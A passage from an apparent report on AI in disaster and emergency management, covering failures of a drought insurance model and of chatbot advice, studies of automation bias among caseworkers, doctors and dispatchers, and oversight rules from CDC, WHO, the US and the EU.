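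The insurer, African Risk Capacity, maintained that the model was robust and that Malawi's input data needed better checking. Reeves blames the model as well, because it left out rising food prices and the lasting effects of the previous year's floods and drought. ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance and would prefer governments to spend the money on social protection, but its criticism here is hard to dismiss. Even the corrected figure was less than a third of the field estimate, although the two do not measure exactly the same thing. An early analysis by the insurer suggested that the modellers had concentrated on matching past droughts, and a model that does this well can still fail when farmers change what they plant.

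The delay was a separate failure. Field surveys had exposed the discrepancy by May, but the correction took another six months because the policy had no set procedure for challenging the model's result. Malawi did not renew the insurance for the next season but later resumed coverage. It received $11.2 million after the 2023–24 drought to help feed around 235,000 households, according to ABC News' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought*.

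### A wind map from a chatbot

Local officials often need more detail than a national forecast provides, and a chatbot will readily generate it. During Hurricane Isaias, a county emergency manager published a chatbot-generated graphic of where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the Alabama coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told Grist that the manager had wanted to focus people on the risk to the county. She said that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", but that the graphic was not meteorologically accurate.

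Grist does not report that the graphic hurt anyone. But it looks like the output of a weather model, so residents have no easy way to tell that it had no reliable forecast behind it. If the predicted winds fail to arrive, residents may trust the county's next warning less, even if it comes from the National Hurricane Center.

Language models can help emergency managers word alerts, which many find difficult. Grist gave a disaster researcher, Jeannette Sutton, a real flood alert from a New Mexico county that told people to evacuate without naming the sender or the area at risk. Software from a company called EM1, trained on Sutton's research, rewrote it in a few seconds. The new version named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater. Where a fact was missing, such as the location of the flood, the software left a labelled blank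 for the official to fill in. The map would have been much safer if the chatbot had done the same. None of the roughly 100 agencies and school districts using EM1's software used it to automate extreme-weather alerts.

### Asking a chatbot whether to leave

Residents also consult chatbots. Hezron Ochiel, a Kenyan communications researcher, tested how chatbots respond to families asking for urgent flood advice in Kenya, Mozambique, Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania, and described the results in the Mail & Guardian. The scenarios included water entering a home at night, a phone with a low battery and conflicting instructions about evacuation.

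Most of the 36 responses gave useful basic advice, such as moving children away from the water and seeking higher ground. The chatbots had more trouble determining whether an official warning was in force for the family's area. Some presented seasonal forecasts or old alerts in ways a reader could mistake for a current local warning, and some listed emergency contacts without adequately verifying them. In the best responses, the chatbot stated that it could not confirm a current warning and directed the family to an official source.

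Thirty-six responses are too few to show how often such errors occur, and Ochiel did not test the platforms evenly or aim to rank them. But the pattern is plausible, because advice to seek higher ground is much the same everywhere, while a warning applies to one place for a few hours. A family that mistakes an expired alert for a current one could travel through floodwater unnecessarily. A family that mistakes a vague seasonal outlook for the latest official advice might stay when it should leave.

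### What emergency managers use now

Emergency managers can choose from many AI products but have little evidence about which ones work. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, identified 1,179 products from 717 companies. About 53% support disaster response, and only 12% support disaster preparation. More than 40% are general-purpose tools with no features designed specifically for emergencies.

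Many of these products could fail when an agency most needs them. Most require a continuous internet connection and a steady supply of data, and a storm can cut off both. One in five depends on another product to function. About two-thirds of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help, which an agency may need if a hurricane makes landfall at night. An agency that relies on such a tool therefore still needs staff who can work without it.

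Jensen and colleagues did not test how well the products perform, and they list as an open research question whether language models can support emergency management effectively. They conclude that most state, local, tribal and territorial emergency offices in the United States are at the earliest stages of adoption. That describes official use, but experts told Grist that many employees already use chatbots through free or personal accounts, often at agencies that do not permit it. A survey of official purchases would therefore have missed the tool behind the Isaias graphic.

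*AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) draws on evidence from the RAND study. The report comes from AIDE, an initiative led by the Markle Foundation. AIDE describes a gap between the useful tools now appearing and emergency managers' ability to adopt them. According to StateScoop, the initiative's reports identify the main obstacle as a lack of governance, purchasing procedures and staff skills, rather than a lack of technology. AIDE's planned remedies include training and pilot projects.

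The United Nations Satellite Centre began using AI in late 2025 to find damaged buildings in satellite images. UN Global Pulse reports that the centre has used the system in 11 emergencies across nine countries, including Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa. The system has saved analysts time and let them cover larger areas. Mistakes can send aid to the wrong street, but analysts can check the results against the images and reports from the ground.

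The US Department of Energy uses AI earlier in an emergency, to report incidents around its sites. Since January 2025 it has used software from the company Dataminr for this, including at sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's public inventory describes the AI as "being used in place of a large team", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. Stephen Weymouth, a Georgetown University professor, interprets this to mean that the AI replaces staff who would otherwise have built and run a similar system, not the experts who respond to incidents. A missed incident could still delay the response, and the inventory does not describe how the department manages the risks.

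## Does human oversight catch bad recommendations?

Officials in Malawi could see that the drought insurance model was wrong but had no set procedure for challenging it. Most of the AI systems described so far leave the final decision to a person, and their designers often present this as a safeguard. This safeguard works only if the person is allowed to refuse the advice, can tell when it is wrong, and acts on that judgement in time.

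Human oversight gives less protection when reviewers lack the authority to refuse bad recommendations, fail to recognise them, or act too late. Suppose a reviewer has the authority to refuse 95% of bad recommendations, recognises 60% of those as bad, and acts in time on 80% of the ones they recognise. The reviewer will stop about 46% of all bad recommendations (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8). A rule that a human must make the final decision guarantees only the authority to refuse.

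### Can people tell when the advice is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Caseworkers like these help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit with complicated eligibility rules. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

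The table shows how often caseworkers answered correctly on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from these results, is the share of suggestions that must be right for the chatbot to do more good than harm.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | about 81% |
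| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | about 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | about 17% |

A chatbot that is 70% accurate would therefore help caseworkers with the hard and medium questions but make them worse at the easy ones. Only four questions were easy, so the result for those is the least certain. Advice helps most when people know little about a problem, and bad advice does the most harm when they would have done well without it.

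The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (the correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match), and they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. They also rejected a lot of correct advice. Those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate scored only 76%, so they would have done much better by accepting all its suggestions.

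Experienced reviewers catch more bad recommendations than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

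These tasks had a right answer that an expert could look up or see in an image. Advice to close schools is much harder to check, because once they close, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had stayed open. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Officials may therefore be more prone to automation bias with policy advice than doctors are with scans.

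Bad AI advice can also remove doubt. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with questions about visual details in films, which the AI model usually got wrong. With its advice, people's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, their confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and the share willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. The participants were not officials, and the researchers chose the questions to make the model fail. But an official who becomes wrongly confident probably won't ask for more data or a second opinion, as they might if they were unsure.

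### Doctors who stopped dangerous doses

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, which had a better result. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of two treatments, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe.

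The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure was 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. The nurse, following a script, tried to talk them out of some of these decisions and succeeded only 5% of the time.

Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the doctors had no time pressure. They knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients, and they chose their own dose before seeing its advice. A recommendation to close every school for a mild outbreak would be similarly extreme. Advice to wait another week before acting would not look extreme, yet such advice did great harm in Britain's first COVID-19 wave.

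The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 5% of recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 42 unsafe and 276 safe ones out of every 1,000. That would be a good trade if the doctors simply chose a sensible dose themselves whenever they stopped a recommendation, but a worse one if stopping a recommendation left a town without an evacuation order.

### Evidence from security and emergency staff

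Few experiments have tested the people who would receive AI advice in a disaster. The nearest evidence comes from the military and homeland security. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample of West Point cadets with a similar sample of the general public and found the cadets less prone to automation bias. Training may be the reason, although people who choose a military career could differ from the public in other ways. The paper also warns that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good.

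Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, ran a simulated crisis with national security decision-makers from across the United States. Participants became wary and less willing to act assertively when they saw AI tools shaping events, but not when AI only helped human analysts. Among those who believed AI could fully replace their own work, this caution disappeared, and education did less to encourage prudent choices. Caution can also do harm in an emergency, since a hesitant official may order an evacuation too late. But the result suggests that an agency should find out what its reviewers believe about AI before relying on them to question AI recommendations.

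### Accepting the advice that fits a prejudice

People can be selective about which algorithmic advice they follow. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. With both sources, however, they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

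Court records show a similar pattern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites research in which judges followed a pretrial risk formula 70% of the time. In sentencing, the defendant's age, employment, marital status and race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. But the review cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so overriding it is not always a mistake.

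Selective acceptance is a problem for emergency planning because counting overrides will not reveal it. If officials accept strict measures for poor districts and reject the same measures for rich ones, the record may still show enough overrides to suggest that oversight is working. To detect selective acceptance, an agency would have to compare how officials treated similar recommendations for different places.

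### When people ignore a good alert

Human review can also make a good system less useful. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial on real emergency calls in Copenhagen. A machine-learning model analysed each call and estimated, second by second, the probability that someone's heart had stopped. When the probability crossed a threshold, the system showed the dispatcher an alert in a randomly chosen half of the calls, and recorded the alert but hid it in the other half.

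Across all the calls the model processed, it recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Among the 654 confirmed arrests in the trial, however, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with an alert from the model and 90.5% without one, a difference that chance could explain. They were no faster with alerts either. Dispatchers in the group that saw alerts missed 22 arrests that the model had flagged on their screens.

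The dispatchers had reason to be sceptical, since about 82% of the alerts were false. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%, which many cities would consider worthwhile. But the choice depends on how busy the ambulances are, which a dispatcher cannot work out during a call. The service should decide how many false alarms it will accept and set the alert threshold to match, instead of leaving each dispatcher to decide whether to trust an alert.

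In Flint, Michigan, a model had been helping crews find the homes most likely to have lead water pipes. After officials set the model aside, a smaller share of excavations found lead. Part of such a decline can occur without any mistake by officials. Crews that start with the likeliest homes will find less lead as they go on, and a city that wants to reassure every household has to dig at some homes where it expects to find none. But if the aim was to remove as much lead as possible on a limited budget, ignoring the model left families drinking water from lead pipes for longer.

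A fair comparison of human and machine error must count missed dangers and false alarms on the same cases and weigh them by the same standard. It must also test the person and the machine together, because how each performs alone does not predict how they perform together. The Copenhagen model was more sensitive than the dispatchers but barely changed what they did. The best chatbots in Gosciak and colleagues' study were nearly perfect, but caseworkers using them still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

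### Can an oversight rule make a bad tool look safe?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, while others tell officials to use their discretion or require human review to be "meaningful". Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They miss errors, often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms, and give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Explaining an algorithm's advice can also increase people's trust in it when it is wrong.

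Rules that require human review can then do harm. They let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm that it would not allow to decide alone, as long as it adds a human reviewer. This reassures legislators and the public, who may not ask whether the tool is good enough to use at all.

Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence. If it is allowed to, the defendant's protection depends on judges recognising its errors, and whether they can is in doubt.

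Oversight rules can also shift blame from the officials who choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. But senior officials had chosen to use the system, which the chief had also said was wrong 96% of the time. At a 2026 panel on crisis management, Ukraine's ambassador to the United Arab Emirates said that if a system recommends a wrong decision, responsibility lies with whoever presses the button. But Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) reports that the Emirates' own teams often had 90 seconds to respond to missiles and drones. It would be unfair to put all the blame on a person who has 90 seconds to judge advice from a system that others chose.

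Later evidence partly counters Green's argument. The intensive-care doctors caught most of the dangerous doses, and the caseworkers did better with a mediocre chatbot than with none, so human review can be useful. Accountability to voters is also a good reason to keep a minister in charge, even one who forecasts infections no better than the software. But it does not ensure that the minister will notice a bad forecast.

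Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would keep human oversight and still allow government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. This process would be far too slow once an epidemic had begun, but most agencies buy their software well before an emergency. The lack of evidence is a larger problem. Jensen and colleagues note that emergency managers choose AI products with limited time, technical capacity and standardised information on how well the products perform.

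Green's argument is strongest for advice such as epidemic recommendations. These are hard to verify, their results take weeks to appear, and the most harmful ones may look moderate. Until someone shows that officials can catch bad recommendations of this kind, an agency should treat human review only as an additional check on a system it already has good reason to trust.

### What a reviewer needs

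In the invented example with three plans, a program that minimised deaths recommended near-total closure. A reviewer who sees only that recommendation and its forecast of 300 deaths has little to question. If the screen also shows the objective, the reviewer can see that the program gave no weight to the amount of closure. If it lists the rejected options, the reviewer will see that moderate measures would need a fifth as much closure and lead to 1,200 deaths. The reviewer may still prefer near-total closure, but will understand the trade-off.

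The reviewer also needs to know how uncertain the forecast is and how old the data are. A written explanation does not replace that information. The doctors in the simulated ward looked more at the AI's recommendation when it was unsafe, but not at the explanations beside it, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate.

Warning reviewers about AI error may help them catch bad recommendations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias in a fictional medical diagnosis task. But Gosciak and colleagues caution that warnings can also reduce trust in correct advice, which the caseworkers in their study already used too little. A promising alternative, which Green also discusses, is to have reviewers write down a provisional decision before they see the system's. This lets them compare the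 two and makes it harder to accept the advice without thinking.

If a system produces 200 alerts a day and checking one properly takes ten minutes, checking them all takes more than 33 hours of work a day. A single reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have under two and a half minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve every decision under this kind of pressure end up rubber-stamping them. The agency would do better to produce fewer alerts, or to have people thoroughly check every high-stakes case and a random sample of the rest.

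At an event in Washington on 12 November 2026, federal officials described how they judge alerts. Deena Disraelly, of the US health department's preparedness agency, said that deciding whether to wake a state or local official at night still depends mainly on human judgement, based on experience and training. Henry Walke, who directs CDC's readiness and response office, said that staff who see a signal sometimes just make a phone call, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. In other cases, a doctor calls about a traveller with symptoms of Ebola, and CDC arranges a consultation and quick testing.

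In Walke's account, staff get new information from someone who can see the patient, rather than just approving or rejecting what a screen shows. This is a much stronger check than rereading the system's output, because the doctor's observation does not share the system's errors. It depends on experienced staff and doctors who know whom to call, and Walke urged continued investment in the workforce.

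A reviewer needs the authority to stop an action, and everyone must know what happens if nobody responds. A busy reviewer lets errors through if recommendations take effect unless someone objects, and delays genuine warnings if they take effect only after approval. For an evacuation, an agency might reasonably send the alert to a second official if the first does not answer. It could require explicit approval for a lockdown, which takes days to prepare anyway.

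The authority to override a system is of little use if officials fear using it. When researchers asked emergency managers about preparing for a flood, 51% said they would be very likely to act if neighbouring managers were doing so, compared with 14% if the neighbours were not. The managers also rated the same preparations lower when the flood turned out to be damaging. An official who overrides a system can therefore expect criticism if the outcome is bad, even if the decision was sound. Recording the official's reasons and the information available at the time would allow a fairer judgement later.

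### CDC's guidance on research agents

CDC offers US state, tribal and local health agencies guidance on "deep research" tools, which search the web in several steps and write a report with citations. It recommends them for clearly defined questions, for quick summaries of public information and for first drafts, provided that an expert can check the result. CDC advises against them when the work involves:

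- sources behind a paywall or login, or sensitive personal data
- statistical precision, such as calculating disease rates or modelling outbreak scenarios
- legal, clinical or ethical judgement
- a comprehensive literature review
- a vague request, or a deadline too tight for expert checking

This list would rule out asking an agent whether to close schools, since the question needs both outbreak modelling and ethical judgement. The warning about deadlines is especially useful because officials will be most tempted to skip the check in an emergency. But the warning also limits a use that CDC recommends, summarising research on emerging health threats, because that work is often urgent.

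The guidance advises agencies to avoid using the tools to interpret laws, but one of its sample prompts asks the tool to review an agreement and decide whether its terms are impermissible for CDC. However, the guidance also says that a qualified reviewer must verify the sources, facts and conclusions, and that a person should be accountable for the final product.

The advice draws on CDC's own tests in 2025. Travis Hoppe, the agency's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that a long internal study had found places where the tool worked and others where it fell short. According to Rogers, CDC worked on the evaluation with OpenAI, which sells such a tool. The guidance gives no error rates, so a local agency cannot tell from it how much checking to plan for.

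### Advice for ministers and governors

WHO's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) warns that AI may over-optimise goals that are easy to measure and overlook harder-to-measure ones, such as social cohesion. The near-total closure plan has this problem. The paper also warns that officials who rely too heavily on AI may lose the ability to challenge it. If a health department replaces its junior analysts with software, it may later have no senior analysts who can recognise a bad forecast.

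WHO recommends treating AI findings as provisional, leaving value judgements to people and requiring a person to approve the next step at set points. It also recommends bias tests, impact assessments and audits after deployment. These measures are sensible, but the paper gives little detail on what the person at each point should check or how an agency would know whether the checks work.

*Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* (Campbell, 2026) discusses US elected officials, who often take charge in a large emergency without public health training. It proposes a six-phase process for integrating AI: defining the problem, building and validating the model, fitting it into existing work, using it in the emergency, monitoring it, and evaluating it afterwards. Before an emergency, agencies would agree on how to override the system. They would also report AI errors much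 as hospitals report accidents, and set conditions for retiring a model.

Campbell illustrates human oversight with a system that forecasts hospital demand during a flu season. A more severe strain appears, the model predicts too few admissions, and epidemiologists catch the error within 48 hours. The example appears to be hypothetical, so although it shows how review should work, it is not evidence that staff would catch a real error that quickly. England's experts took much longer to realise how far COVID-19 had spread in early 2020.

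Campbell also suggests logging officials' disagreements with the model and using them to retrain it. That could help when the officials are right. If they override the model because of prejudice or political pressure, retraining would teach it to repeat their mistakes, so an agency should first check the disagreements against what happened. It would also make sense to divide the review. Epidemiologists are better placed to question a forecast, while an elected governor should decide how much a week of school closure matters.

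### What US and EU law require

The main federal rules in the United States come from the White House budget office, whose 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to apply extra safeguards, including human oversight, to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that chose which people to quarantine would probably qualify. A language model that drafted one of several briefings on school closures might not, even if its wording shaped the decision.

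The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, whereas governors and local officials make many of the decisions in an epidemic or flood. At least 30 states have issued guidance on how their agencies may use AI, according to Campbell. Maryland, for instance, requires state bodies to list and assess their high-risk systems. But a December 2025 executive order authorises the federal government to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a national framework and to withhold funding. Campbell warns that this could make it harder for states to adapt safeguards to local health needs.

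Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a system's output), disregard that output and stop the system. These requirements go further than a right to refuse a recommendation, but they cannot ensure that a tired official will recognise a bad one.

The list of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The Copenhagen model is this kind of system. The list does not include advice on epidemic policy, so a system that recommended nationwide school closures or travel restrictions would not count as high-risk for that reason alone, although it could affect far more people than ambulance dispatch software.
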